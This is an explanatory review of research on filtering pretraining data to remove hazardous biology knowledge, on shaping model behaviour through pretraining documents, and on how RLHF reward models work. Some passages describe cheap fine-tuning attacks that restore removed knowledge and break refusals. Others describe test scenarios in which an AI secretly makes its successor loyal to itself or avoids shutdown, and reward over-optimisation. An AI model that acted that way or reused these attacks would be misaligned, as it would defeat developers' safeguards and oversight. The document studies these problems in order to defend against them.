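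Word removal withstood about 13 times as much hostile fine-tuning as RMU, a well-known method for making a finished model "unlearn" a subject. Document filtering withstood only about 1.5 times as much. O'Brien and colleagues found a much larger advantage for document filtering over other safeguards, but they tested whether the model could answer questions. Rathi and Radford instead measured how much training the model needed to predict medical text as well as an unfiltered model does, which it may achieve by picking up vocabulary and style.

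### What biology and medicine lose

The *Deep Ignorance* filter was deliberately crude. On a test set that included web pages, its word list caught 98% of the documents it was meant to catch, but 56% of the documents it flagged were false positives. The list includes "inactivated vaccine", "bioinformatics" and "immunosuppressive therapies", so an ordinary paper on vaccinating transplant patients could easily contain two of its terms.

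O'Brien and colleagues published a few random examples of the midtraining documents that the weak filter removed after a classifier had reviewed them. They include a review of possible infectious causes of Crohn's disease, a study of blood cells from hepatitis B patients, and an encyclopedia article on combining antibiotics against resistant bacteria. The filter also removed an article on oil prices during the pandemic, a report on a cancelled college basketball tournament, and a programmer's question about protecting code from copying. The losses outside medicine are harmless because the web has plenty of other writing on those subjects. Hepatitis B research is scarcer, and the clinic's firm would want it in its model's training data.

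A better classifier would avoid some of this. With the threshold at 50% instead of 1%, the two-stage filter removed only 0.94% of the pretraining documents. The researchers trained and published a model on that data, but their table of results does not include it, so it is unclear how much less safe the higher threshold makes the model. They expect that building more precise filters is a solvable engineering problem.

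Some of the loss will probably remain even with perfect labels, because dangerous and useful knowledge overlap. The same facts may help someone design a vaccine or a weapon. In *Mark, Don't Erase*, Lee, Han and Yun (2026) trained a 14-billion-parameter model to refuse weapons-related questions, then looked at how it represented questions internally. They drew a boundary around 90% of the WMDP-Bio questions, and 43% of the questions from a standard virology test fell inside it.

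Lee and colleagues conclude that developers should keep hazardous knowledge in the model and control when the model uses it. They place a special marker before hazardous sentences in training, then teach the model to answer hazardous questions when the marker is present and refuse them when it is absent. Their 14-billion-parameter model refused 33 of 166 ordinary virology questions, compared with 97 after plain refusal training. They compared the method with refusal training and unlearning, but not with a pretraining filter.

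For a company that runs its own model, this is a serious alternative to filtering. It does not work for published weights, because the downloaded file would contain both the hazardous knowledge and a marker trained to bring it out. Lee and colleagues explicitly exclude attackers who hold the weights. An upstream developer who publishes weights therefore has a stronger reason to accept some loss of useful biology from filtering.

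Leaving out a subject also creates a risk, because the model does not reliably decline questions about it. Rathi and Radford's filtered models often answered health questions with nonsense, in one case describing bone cysts as "a type of bacteria". Other answers were fluent but false, which is worse for a patient. Refusal training can help. After it, models trained with word removal refused medical questions about twice as often as unfiltered models did, with no notable increase in refusals elsewhere. Models trained with document filtering refused many harmless requests too. The word-filtered models could identify medicine as unfamiliar but had trouble telling one medical field from another, so a developer who filtered several subjects could not easily set a different policy for each.

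Filtering works better on knowledge than on behaviour such as toxicity, which does not depend on a small set of precise facts.

### What it costs to put the knowledge back

Protein models allow a cleaner test of durability because databases record which organism a protein comes from, so researchers can remove viral proteins far more exactly than they can remove a topic from web pages. A protein language model learns to fill in hidden amino acids in a protein's chain, much as a text model learns to predict words. Biologists use such models to predict things such as how a mutation will affect a protein. Developers usually publish the weights, and some already filter the training data. ESM3-open's data excludes a large set of viral proteins, and the data for Evo 2, which models genomes, excludes viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms.

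Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, trained models with 8 million to 3 billion parameters on the ESM-2 design. Their widest filter removed all viral proteins and their close relatives, 4.8% of the entries. The models got worse at viral proteins and stayed about as good at others. As in Rathi and Radford's work, the effect grew with size. From the smallest model to the largest, models trained without viral proteins improved only 36% as much as unfiltered models at predicting viral mutations, but 99% as much on other proteins.

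The average hides large differences between viruses. In the largest model, most of the loss was on retroviruses, the family that includes HIV. The model's predictions of mutation effects were almost as good as before for the family that includes influenza. A developer who checked only the average would wrongly think the filter had worked for influenza.

Maiwald and colleagues then fine-tuned the filtered models on the withheld viral proteins, which restored the lost performance at every model size. The 3-billion-parameter model needed the most compute, between 14 and 24 exaFLOPs (one exaFLOP is 10¹⁸ arithmetic operations). An H100, a common AI chip, can do at most about 10¹⁵ operations a second, and the researchers assume that training achieves 34% of that. At this rate, 24 exaFLOPs take one chip about 20 hours. If the chip rents for $4 an hour, recovering the model's performance costs $47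 to $79.

They make a similar estimate for *Deep Ignorance*. O'Brien and colleagues reported about 17 hours on two H200 chips for their attacks, which Maiwald and colleagues take to cover all four runs:

- Two chips for 17 hours make 34 chip-hours, or 8.5 per run on average.
- Two of the four runs adjusted every weight, which takes longer than the lighter method in the other two, so one full run needs about 10 chip-hours.
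- At $5 per chip-hour, that is $50, which they round up to "less than $100".

A separate calculation gives nearly the same result. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter per token, so training 6.9 billion parameters on 305 million tokens takes about 1.3 × 10¹⁹ operations, or about 10 hours at the speed assumed for the protein models. The original training of one *Deep Ignorance* model took about 15,600 chip-hours.

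The arithmetic is sound, but it gives the cost of the attack that O'Brien and colleagues ran, and they report that the models resisted that attack. Maiwald and colleagues assume that the same 10,000 steps recover the lost performance. If the models had not fully recovered by then, recovery would cost more. The cost would have to be far higher to matter, since even ten times as much training would cost $500.

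O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2026) concede most of this in the conference version of *Deep Ignorance*. They accept that somebody who can run 100 steps of fine-tuning can almost certainly run thousands more at little extra cost, but argue that the data is the expensive part. The WMDP datasets and tests cost more than $200,000 to make, so an attacker might have to spend tens of thousands of dollars and find experts to help. Truly dangerous text could be even harder to assemble than the fairly harmless substitute used in WMDP. They add that nobody yet understands how the effort spent on such a dataset relates to the damage it can do.

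The strength of this reply depends on the subject. It fails for viral proteins, because most of the sequences are in public databases, and Maiwald and colleagues consider it reasonable to leave the cost of data out of their estimate. It is stronger for weapons, where some of the knowledge may never have been published. WMDP-Bio falls between the two. Its papers came from PubMed, a public index of biomedical research, so an attacker would have to select them but not write them. Part of the $200,000 paid for test questions that an attacker would not need. A filter that finds documents to remove can also find documents to train on, so developers have a reason to keep the removed text private, as O'Brien and colleagues did.

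On this evidence, how well a pretraining filter protects a released model depends mostly on how hard the missing text is to find. Computing costs too little to give much protection at these model sizes, though Maiwald and colleagues found that recovery costs more for larger models and think the cost could become a real obstacle for much larger ones. They also found some support for controlling data. When they removed only certain virus families, the models mostly could not fill the gap with what they had learned about other viruses, so anyone who wants to restore that ability needs data on those families.

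### Training against the removed text

Filtering normally removes dangerous documents from the training data. *DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) instead keeps them and trains the model to predict them poorly while it learns everything else. The paper also uses medicine as the stand-in for a dangerous subject and biology as the related subject.

They began with document filtering and removed the most medical documents, up to 20% of the corpus. Training on the remaining text proceeded as usual. After every 50 ordinary steps, the software took one step in the opposite direction on the most strongly medical documents, which made up 5% of the corpus. In simplified form, the two kinds of step are:

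ordinary step: *θ* ← *θ* − *η* ∇*ℓ*(kept text)

suppression step: *θ* ← *θ* + *cη* ∇*ℓ*(removed medical text)

*θ* stands for the weights, *ℓ* for the usual prediction penalty and ∇*ℓ* for the direction in which the penalty rises fastest. An ordinary step moves the weights in the opposite direction to improve predictions, while a suppression step moves them along ∇*ℓ* to make predictions worse. The step size is *η*, and *c* sets the strength of the suppression. Glarou and Jaggi set *c* to 5 for most models and 3 for the largest.

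Training software keeps a running record of recent steps and uses it to smooth the next one. When ordinary and suppression steps shared this record, the models lost knowledge of biology as well as medicine, and most of the additional medical damage vanished within a few steps of fine-tuning. Keeping separate records for the two kinds of step confined the damage mainly to medicine.

Glarou and Jaggi measured durability by fine-tuning each model on PubMed text until it predicted such text as well as an unfiltered model did. The table shows how many tokens this took.

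| Method | 113 million parameters | 1.03 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Document filtering | 0.13 million | 0.10 million |
| Word filtering | 0.16 million | 0.23 million |
| Document filtering, then unlearning (RMU) | 0.17 million | 0.15 million |
| DETER | 0.39 million | 2.09 million |

DETER lasted 3 times as long as document filtering alone in the smallest model, and its advantage grew with each increase in size, reaching a factor of 20 at about 1 billion parameters. Document filtering did not become more resistant as models grew, which is evidence against the idea that scale alone will make dangerous knowledge harder to restore to a filtered language model. Protein models behaved differently in this respect, and nobody has yet explained why.

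DETER moderately reduced the model's knowledge of neighbouring subjects. The largest model lost somewhat more biology knowledge than with document filtering, but clearly less than with word filtering. Classifier mistakes do more harm with DETER than with plain filtering. If the classifier wrongly labels a useful biology paper as medical, the model may both miss the paper and be trained against it.

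The 2.09 million tokens are about the length of fifteen or twenty books, and equal to 0.01% of the tokens used in pretraining. Under the same assumptions about speed and price as for the protein models, training on them would take less than a minute on one H100 and cost about four cents. The attack in *Deep Ignorance* used almost 150 times as many tokens.

That comparison is a little unfair to DETER, because catching up on general medical text is easier than learning to answer hard questions about it. On medical test questions, the DETER models were still behind the models with document filtering alone when the attack ended, although word filtering had caught up with DETER by then. But Glarou and Jaggi report that every method they tried failed within the attacker's budget. They showed that the order of magnitude can change, in models far smaller than any a company would release. They did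 not test larger models, a dangerous subject, or DETER combined with word filtering, which they suggest as the next step.

### Confining a subject to removable parameters

Other methods let the model learn the dangerous subject, but only in a part of the network that the developer can remove. In gradient routing, which Cloud and colleagues introduced in 2024, the developer reserves some parameters for the subject before training starts. Training on text about that subject changes only those parameters, and the developer deletes them before release.

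This has two possible advantages over filtering. Maiwald and colleagues note that one training run yields two models, so a company could publish the version without the subject and offer the complete one to vetted laboratories. That would reduce the loss to legitimate biology, though only for researchers the company agrees to serve. The method could also, in principle, tolerate a classifier's mistakes better than a filter does, because once the reserved parameters have begun to specialise, they may absorb related material that nobody labelled. Rathi and Radford regard this as promising for very capable models, for which good labels will be harder to get.

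Evidence for these methods is still limited. In July 2026, Roland and colleagues tested one on language models with up to 5 billion parameters and found that, like filtering, it became more effective as the models grew. Glarou and Jaggi did not compare DETER with any of these methods, but they name the one from Shilov and colleagues as a comparison still to be made. A recipient could also train the parameters that remain after deletion on the missing subject, so for an open-weight release the method would have to pass the same fine-tuning tests as a filter.

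## Can pretraining data shape how a model behaves?

Removing toxic or harmful text from pretraining data can leave a model harder to make safe later. This is puzzling because removing biology papers did keep models ignorant of dangerous biology. Researchers have had more success shaping behaviour by rewriting harmful text instead of removing it, or by adding examples of good conduct. These methods clearly change how small models behave, but the effects looked much weaker when other teams tried larger models and more realistic tests in 2026.

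### Adding toxic text on purpose

In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a series of models with about a billion parameters from scratch. They used the same 20 billion or so tokens of C4, the cleaned web corpus, for every model. For most models, they also added posts from 4chan, an anonymous forum they chose as a source of almost purely toxic text, without removing any of the clean text. The forum's share of the data ranged from zero to 25%, in steps of five percentage points.

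Before any further treatment, models pretrained on more 4chan data were mostly more toxic, as expected. The order reversed when the researchers tried to reduce the toxicity. The table gives scores from 0 to 100 on ToxiGen, a set of prompts about 13 demographic groups, where higher scores mean more toxic answers.

| Treatment after pretraining | Clean data only | 10% 4chan |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 |
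| Prompt asking for respectful answers | 32.1 | 29.1 |
| Training on example answers | 39.3 | 37.6 |
| Training on preferences between answers (DPO) | 38.9 | 27.5 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 |

Steering means finding the direction in the model's internal activity that corresponds to toxicity, then pushing the activity away from that direction while the model generates text.

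Li and colleagues explain the reversal by how a network stores concepts. A model has to represent more concepts than it has internal dimensions, so some of them share directions. If **v**ᵢ is the direction for concept *i*, written as a vector of length 1, the researchers define its entanglement as its largest overlap with any other concept:

*E*ᵢ = max |**v**ᵢ · **v**ⱼ|, over all *j* ≠ *i*

Entanglement is 0 when a concept has a direction to itself and 1 when it shares its direction completely with another. In a toy network with 12 features and only 4 dimensions, features that were rare in the training data were more entangled, and adding data about them reduced the overlap. If the same holds for toxicity, a model trained on plenty of abusive text can suppress toxicity with less damage to everything else. The evidence from the billion-parameter models is less direct. Simple classifiers applied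 to the models' internal activity recognised toxic text slightly better, on average, in the model trained on the most 4chan data.

Toxicity after steering was lowest with 10% 4chan data and rose again at higher percentages. Strong steering made both models worse at predicting ordinary text, and the effect was larger for the model trained with 4chan data.

The steering results matter least for published weights, because anyone who runs the model without steering has the more toxic of the two models. Preference training changes the weights themselves, and the 4chan data still lowered the score by 11 points when that method was used. With training on example answers, the data lowered the score by less than two points.

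### Marking and rewriting harmful text

The idea of using preferences during pretraining goes back to *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences* (Korbak, Shi and colleagues, 2023). Until then, developers had almost always waited until pretraining was over to use them. Korbak's team used automatic scorers in place of human judgment to rate every sentence or line of the training data, separately for toxicity, personal information and badly formatted code. They then trained models with 124 million parameters and compared five ways of using the scores.

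Conditional training worked best overall. It puts a "good" or "bad" marker before each sentence according to its score and trains the model on all of the text. To get a clean answer, a user starts the model off with the "good" marker. The average toxicity score of the model's text fell from 0.0141 to 0.0011, on a scale from 0 to 1. Using markers throughout pretraining also worked much better than introducing them in later fine-tuning. However, *Aligning language models with human preferences* (2024) reports that filtering did better on a programming test, and that a method that trains the model to make bad sentences less likely was more robust to prompts designed to draw out toxic text.

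Filtering also reduced toxicity in these experiments, consistent with the top row of the table above. It makes a model's output cleaner before further training, but problems appear in later training or under attack. Conditional training has a different weakness when the weights are public, because a user can begin the prompt with the "bad" marker instead.

Maini, Goyal and colleagues went further in *Safety Pretraining* (2025) and rewrote the harmful text. They scored web pages from 0 (safe) to 5 (very harmful), then used a language model to rewrite pages that scored 1 to 3, keeping the facts but explaining the harm. One page showing a postcard of a lynching became a conversation in which a parent tells a child about racism. Pages that scored 4 or 5 became dialogues in which an assistant refuses a harmful request and gives its reasons. The team then turned these dialogues into articles that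 teach the same moral lesson, and called these articles moral education. They trained models with 1.7 billion parameters on different versions of the data.

After pretraining, all the models received the same ordinary safety training, and almost none of them complied with harmful requests. They differed once the researchers fine-tuned them on school mathematics problems, which are unrelated to safety. The table shows how often each model complied with harmful requests after this fine-tuning.

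| Pretraining data | Harmful requests that succeeded |
|---|---|
| All pages, unchanged | 38.8% |
| Only pages that scored 0 | 43.8% |
| With rewritten pages added | 33.6% |
| With refusals added as well | 25.1% |
| With moral education added as well | 20.0% |

Training on only the safest pages made the model five points worse than not filtering at all. Maini and colleagues think that a model that has never seen harmful text does not learn how to respond to it. The gains from the added material are more convincing because they are larger, but some of them may come from practice, since the refusal dialogues closely resemble the test, in which a user asks for something harmful and the model should decline.

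The team's best result, about 8%, came from also inserting a warning marker at random points in harmful text, so that the model learns to predict the marker when a passage is turning harmful. As the model writes, a search method called SafeBeam keeps several possible continuations and repeatedly discards the half in which the marker is most likely to come next. The rate was about 30% when the researchers introduced the marker only in fine-tuning, so introducing it during pretraining mattered. But SafeBeam, like steering, is optional, so 20% is the more relevant figure for an open-weight release.

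### Why filtering might work for facts and fail for behaviour

O'Brien and colleagues suggest an explanation for the puzzle in *Deep Ignorance*. Scientific knowledge is precise, and a model gets it from a small part of the training data. If a developer removes that part, the model has no other way to learn, for example, which mutations let a virus spread through the air. A propensity such as rudeness, or willingness to go along with a harmful request, needs no precise facts, so it can emerge in a model that has never read an example of it. On this view, Li and colleagues and Maini and colleagues are right that a model may need to see bad behaviour to avoid it, but this does not apply to knowledge.

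O'Brien and colleagues present this as speculation and tested it once, on two models from *Safety Pretraining*. One was trained on unfiltered data and the other on data without toxic and harmful text. Fine-tuning on 3,900 harmful requests and answers broke down the filtered model's refusals almost as easily as the other model's. The filtered model was also much more vulnerable than the other to prompts containing several examples of an assistant complying with harmful requests.

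Both results fit the hypothesis but cannot establish it, because the models were about a quarter of the size of those in the biology experiments, and the filters and tests also differed. A better experiment would train two models of the same kind, with a body of facts removed from one's training data and a similar amount of text containing examples of a behaviour removed from the other's. Researchers would then attack both models with the same amount of fine-tuning. If the hypothesis is right, the facts should take far more training to restore than the behaviour. Repeating the experiment at several model sizes would show whether the difference persists as models grow.

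Whether a model helps with a dangerous request often depends on both its knowledge and its behavior. For example, a model can help someone make a nerve agent only if it has learned the chemistry and complies with the request. If knowledge and behavior can be treated separately, an upstream developer should filter the chemistry out of the pretraining data and use other methods to train the model to refuse.

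### Showing a model how an AI should act

Web text contains many stories and articles about AI systems that deceive people or escape their control. A model told "You are an AI assistant" might behave like those systems. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard et al., 2026) tested this by training four models with 6.9 billion parameters whose training data differed only in its text about AI.

To measure behaviour, the researchers had Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model, write 4,174 questions based on texts about AI safety. Each question describes a situation and offers two actions. In one question, an AI designing its successor can make the successor faithful to the developers' goals or secretly loyal to the AI's own. The bad option always brings some advantage, such as avoiding shutdown. The researchers asked each question in eight formats, and in both answer orders so that a preference for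 the first answer would not distort the score.

They also generated training documents for 2,671 of the questions, which came mainly from articles and similar sources. The documents were news stories, research papers, film plots and other texts in which an AI faces a similar situation and chooses well or badly. Each question had about 2,800 documents of each kind. The other 1,503 questions came from a textbook and had no matching documents, so they tested whether what the model learned carried over.

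| Pretraining data | Bad choices, article questions | Bad choices, textbook questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| About 1% added, AI behaving badly | 51% | 40% |
| About 1% added, AI behaving well | 9% | 6% |

Adding good examples worked far better than removing text about AI, even though the filter flagged 9.3% of the pretraining documents. The bad examples had little effect, and none on the textbook questions.

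The second row seems to conflict with the hypothesis in *Deep Ignorance*, because a filter did change a propensity. The result and the hypothesis can still both be right. A model learns how AI systems usually act partly from text about AI, so removing that text may work somewhat like removing a fact. The table also shows how the models behaved before any attack, whereas the hypothesis is about which safeguards last.

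Tice and colleagues then gave all four models the same post-training, first on 2.15 million conversations and then on 270,000 pairs of better and worse answers. With an added instruction to be helpful, harmless and honest, the model pretrained on good examples chose badly 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model pretrained on ordinary data. The difference from pretraining therefore persisted, although the post-training was simpler than what leading companies use.

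After post-training, even the model pretrained on examples of AI behaving badly did better than the ordinary one. Tice's team, like Li's, suggest that more examples of a behaviour in pretraining may make it easier to train away. The improvement weakens the simplest version of the theory, in which a model just imitates the AI systems described in its training data. Post-training also made the model pretrained on good examples slightly worse. The researchers blame a mismatch in subject, since the safety examples in post-training dealt mostly with dangerous or toxic user requests, and the pretraining documents with deception and power-seeking by an AI.

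With the added documents, average scores on seven tests of general ability fell from 49% to 45%. Scores on two of the tests, school science and reasoning about everyday physical tasks, fell by 11 points each. Some of the drop may be due to chance, because each model took about 20,000 chip-hours to train and the team lacked the resources to repeat the runs.

The study's main weakness is that it measures behaviour by asking models to choose between two labelled options, one of them plainly wrong. In real use, a model rarely faces such a choice, and it may have to notice for itself that a decision has a moral side. A model could also score well by picking the option that sounds more like the documents it has read. The textbook questions rule out the simplest form of this, but they have the same format and author as the other questions. Tice and colleagues acknowledge that the questions are simplistic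 and that their models were too weak for long tasks with tools. They also found that the good examples did not prevent emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on one narrow kind of bad behaviour makes a model behave badly much more generally.

### Early or late in pretraining

Developers would prefer to make these changes late, because restarting pretraining for every new idea is expensive. Tice and colleagues got most of the benefit with a tenth of the documents by adding the good examples only in midtraining, roughly the last tenth of training. When they added the examples only in the last 1% of training, the model chose badly 15.2% of the time after post-training, compared with 13.2% for the model that had read good examples throughout. Adding the documents late lowered general ability by about two points instead of four.

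Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, varied when they introduced the rewritten pages, refusals and warning markers from *Safety Pretraining*. Three models switched from safe pages alone to a mixture that included this material after 0%, 20% or 60% of 600 billion training tokens. A fourth model trained on safe pages alone throughout.

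The best starting point depended on how the model generated text. With ordinary generation, starting at 20% or 60% usually gave the safest models. With SafeBeam, starting immediately was best, probably because the model had longer to learn to associate the warning marker with harmful text. Before post-training, the model trained only on safe pages was the least safe of the four under ordinary generation, consistent with the same group's earlier finding. Models that started later were also trained on less of the new material, so timing and quantity changed together. Sam and colleagues argue that safety did not rise steadily with quantity, which suggests that timing had its own effect.

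In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026) wrote a constitution, a list of principles for an assistant, and had a language model comment on about a tenth of the pretraining documents from that assistant's point of view. Half of the commented text was harmful and half was harmless. The comments averaged 53 tokens. They trained one model on the comments throughout pretraining and another on the same comments only at the end.

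Introducing the comments early was clearly better for values. The model trained on the comments throughout followed the constitution more closely than the late version and chose the risky option less often in moral dilemmas that its training had not covered. The late version did no better on the dilemmas than a model trained without any comments. It resisted jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's refusals, at least as well as the early version.

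The early model's advantage on the dilemmas grew from about 4 percentage points with 1.7 billion parameters and 100 billion tokens to 19 points with 3 billion parameters and 500 billion tokens. The researchers increased model size and data together, so it is unclear which one mattered. If the trend continues, adding values late will work less and less well as models grow, contrary to what the results of Tice and colleagues suggest. The two teams used different documents and tests, and nobody has compared the methods directly.

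The gains also shrank when the post-training examples did not match the assistant described in the comments. A downstream developer who post-trains a published base model on their own examples may therefore lose much of what the upstream developer put in.

### Larger models and harder tests

In *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (March 2026), OpenAI tested the documents from *Alignment Pretraining* on a much stronger model. The model was about the size of o4-mini, a reasoning model that OpenAI released in 2025. One copy trained on 230,000 documents about AI behaving well, a second on the same number about AI behaving badly, and a third on neither set. All three then went through reinforcement learning on mathematics, code and reasoning problems.

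On the original two-option questions, the copies ranked in the expected order, though with smaller gaps. The effect mostly disappeared in tests that looked less like the documents. In conversations, the copies trained on either kind of document behaved as well as the untreated copy or better, and on one test the copy trained on documents about bad behaviour did best. In tasks where the model acted on its own, such as coding problems it could pass only by cheating, the average scores of the three copies did not differ significantly.

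OpenAI suggests that reading about AI misconduct of either kind may make the subject more prominent to the model, so that it learns good behaviour faster in later training. The experiment left out safety training to isolate the effect of the documents, so it does not show whether good examples and safety training work better together, which is how Tice and colleagues propose to use them. It also tested only late training, which Minder and colleagues say is less effective for shaping values. Still, it is the closest test so far of how a company would use the method, and it found almost no benefit. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, likewise expects pretraining to affect a model's alignment much less than post-training does.

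In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) examined what happens when later training conflicts with the earlier documents. They invented a world in which a model assigns crews to trading ships. They trained one version of their largest model, GLM-4.5-Air, on 190 million tokens about dispatchers who follow a charter of fair rules, and another on the same amount about dispatchers who maximise profit. They then fine-tuned both on 8,192 examples in which the two motives led to the same choice.

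When the motives later conflicted, the charter model followed the charter 90% of the time and the profit model chose profit 92% of the time. The documents had determined which motive each model followed, which the fine-tuning had left open. The researchers then repeated the fine-tuning with 164 of the examples (2%) replaced by ones that favoured the opposite motive. After that, the charter model followed the charter only 13% of the time, and the profit model chose profit 46% of the time.

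In conversation, the charter model still described and endorsed the charter about as often as before. A developer who tested it by asking about its principles would have missed the change.

The documents also only partly made up for incomplete fine-tuning. In another experiment, the fine-tuning examples covered five of the charter's seven rules. All the models learned those five, with or without the documents. Training on the documents raised GLM-4.5-Air's compliance with the other two rules from 19% to 53%, and the smaller Gemma 3 27B's from 26% to 37%. The improvement was smaller when the documents described those two rules without showing anyone following them.

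These results are consistent with *Safety Pretraining*, where good behaviour mostly survived fine-tuning on mathematics. Training on mathematics problems does not push a model to change how it treats harmful requests, while the 164 examples rewarded the opposite of what the charter model had learned. Baines and colleagues caution that companies may use better methods than the public ones copied in their study. But if 164 examples are enough to undo what a model has learned, a downstream developer could include that many by accident.

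## How is human feedback turned into training?

Developers use human feedback to train a model in two main ways. People write good answers for the model to imitate, and they compare the model's own answers, which developers turn into a score that training tries to raise. Meta collected more than a million such comparisons for Llama 2 in 2023. Open-weight developers who describe their methods today mostly use other models to judge answers, though the mathematics of training has changed less.

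### From a content policy to example answers

The work starts with a written policy, because people can't judge answers consistently without a shared description of a good one. Meta's policy for Llama 2 covered three broad kinds of risk: crime, hateful or harmful behaviour (including self-harm), and unqualified advice on medicine, law or money. Under the policy, the model should respond to a risky request by first dealing with any immediate danger, then explaining the risks, then adding further information if possible. For example, if someone writes that a friend has swallowed a box of paracetamol and wants to sleep it off, the answer should open with the emergency number and then explain what the drug does to the liver.

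Annotators next wrote prompts designed to make the model give unsafe answers, using tricks such as false premises, role play and misspelling. They also wrote a safe answer to each prompt. Meta mixed these pairs with ordinary examples, such as a poem for memorising the first ten chemical elements.

In supervised fine-tuning, the model trains on these prompts and answers much as it trained on web pages, by predicting the next token. The difference is that only the answer counts towards the penalty:

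*L* = −Σ log *p*(*y*ₜ | prompt, earlier answer tokens)

The sum runs over the answer's tokens *y*ₜ. The model reads the prompt but gets no training in writing prompts.

Touvron and colleagues at Meta found that a small number of careful training examples worked better than a large number of mediocre ones. They set aside millions of examples from public collections and used their own instead, and they stopped collecting at 27,540. Examples from different suppliers led to markedly different models. When the team compared 180 human-written answers with the fine-tuned model's, the model's were often just as good. Its safe answers also tended to be more detailed than the average annotator's, so after a few thousand safety examples the team stopped asking people to write safe answers and asked them to choose between the model's.

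### From comparisons to a score

For each comparison, an annotator wrote a prompt, read answers from two versions of the model, and chose one. The annotator also rated the chosen answer as significantly better, better, slightly better, or hardly different from the other. Meta collected helpfulness and safety comparisons separately, with different instructions for each. It gathered a total of 1,418,091 comparisons and added about 1.5 million from public datasets.

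In 18% of Meta's safety comparisons, the preferred answer was safe and the other was unsafe. In 47% both were safe, and in the remaining 35% both were unsafe, so the annotator was choosing the less bad one. Meta excluded every comparison in which an annotator preferred an unsafe answer to a safe one.

People can't score the huge number of answers a model produces during training, so developers train a reward model to predict which answers people would choose. Meta started from a copy of the chat model and replaced its last layer so that it output a single score instead of probabilities for the next token. It used a copy because a reward model that had less knowledge than the chat model might fail to detect the error in a fluent but false answer and reward it.

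If the reward model gives answers A and B the scores *r*(A) and *r*(B), the usual formula for the probability that a person prefers A is:

*P*(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(*r*(A) − *r*(B))))

If A and B have equal scores, *P*(A over B) is one half. This probability depends only on the difference between the scores, so adding ten points to every score would not change it. When the annotator chose A, the loss for that comparison is −log *P*(A over B).

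If A scores 2.0 and B scores 0.5, the difference is 1.5 and the predicted probability that the annotator chooses A is 0.82. If the annotator does choose A, the loss is 0.20. If the annotator chooses B, the loss is −log 0.18, or 1.70, and training pushes the two scores much harder in the other direction.

Meta changed this loss slightly to use the annotators' degrees of preference. It subtracted a margin from the difference in scores, and made the margin larger when the annotator had called one answer significantly better. With a margin of 1, for example, the loss above rises from 0.20 to 0.47, so the reward model has to move the two scores further apart to bring the loss back down.

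The resulting scores were only a rough guide to people's choices. On safety comparisons that Meta had held back, its safety reward model gave the annotator's preferred answer the higher score 64.5% of the time, against 50% for guessing. The figure was 94.3% when the annotator had called one answer significantly better, and 55.3% when the annotator saw hardly any difference. People also agree with one another less on close pairs, so some of this error probably can't be removed.

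### Raising the score without moving too far

The simpler way to use a reward model is rejection sampling. The language model writes several answers to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and the developer fine-tunes the language model on the best one. The alternative is reinforcement learning, for which Meta used proximal policy optimisation (PPO). This algorithm uses one answer per prompt and updates the weights after every batch.

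Meta trained five successive versions of Llama 2's chat model this way. It used only rejection sampling until the fourth, then followed it with PPO. Annotators compared answers from the latest models every week, because a reward model becomes unreliable on answers unlike those it was trained on. The third version got worse at rhyming because it had learned only from the second version's answers. Meta fixed this by bringing back the best answers from earlier versions.

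A model that only chased the reward could drift into strange text that happened to score well. The standard objective therefore charges it for moving away from its starting point:

maximise average of [*r*(*y*) − *β* log(*π*(*y*) / *π*₀(*y*))]

Here *π*(*y*) is the probability that the current model gives answer *y*, and *π*₀(*y*) is the model's probability of giving *y* before reinforcement learning. The average is over the current model's answers. The average of the logarithm is called the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, and *β* sets how heavily it is penalized.

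Llama 2's *β* was 0.01 for the two smaller models and 0.005 for the two larger ones. The average answer in Meta's comparisons was 234 tokens long. If training makes each of those tokens 25% more likely, the logarithm comes to about 52, and with *β* at 0.01 the answer loses about half a point.

Meta kept separate reward models for helpfulness and safety because a single one would have had to learn two goals that sometimes conflict. A clear recipe for a bomb is helpful in the narrow sense. During PPO, a fixed rule decided which score to use:

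*r* = safety score, if staff had tagged the prompt as risky or the safety score is below 0.15

*r* = helpfulness score, otherwise

Both scores run from 0 to 1 at this point. Meta then stretched and standardised them so that they balanced properly against the penalty. For a short story request, which nobody would tag as risky, the helpfulness score is normally used. But if the story contains working bomb instructions and its safety score is 0.05, the safety score is used instead, however well the story is written.

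On Meta's safety test set, 89% of the answers that scored below the 0.15 threshold were unsafe, but only 55% of all unsafe answers scored below it. The unsafe answers that scored higher mattered mainly for untagged prompts, because the safety score was always used for tagged ones.

Touvron and colleagues also varied the amount of safety data from none to about 100,000 examples while keeping the helpfulness data at about 900,000. Safety scores rose a great deal and average helpfulness stayed level, but the model refused harmless requests more often. Meta measured both safety and helpfulness with its own reward models, which is a weakness when the same kind of model also guides the training.

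### When a higher score means a worse answer

Reward over-optimisation happens when training keeps raising the reward model's score after the answers have stopped getting better. Because the reward model has learned from a limited set of comparisons, it makes mistakes, and training reinforces answers that it wrongly scores highly. For example, if the reward model slightly favours long answers, the model being trained becomes long-winded. *Rufus-Air* (2026), an open recipe for post-training, subtracts a length penalty from the reward.

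Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured the effect of optimising a language model too far against a reward model in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). Asking people at every step would have cost too much, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human raters. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on its judgments. When they optimised a language model against a smaller reward model, that reward model's score kept rising, while the large model's score rose, levelled off and could then fall.

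For the method of picking the best of many answers, a simple curve fitted the large model's score:

*R*(*d*) = *d*(*a* − *bd*)

*R* is the gain over the starting point, *d* is the square root of the KL divergence, and *a* and *b* depend on the small reward model. The gain peaks at *d* = *a*/(2*b*). At twice that distance it is back to zero, so the model is no better than it was at the start, even though the reward model scores it much higher. Larger reward models allowed more improvement before the decline. In these experiments the KL penalty worked much like stopping early and did not make the answers better at a given distance from the start.

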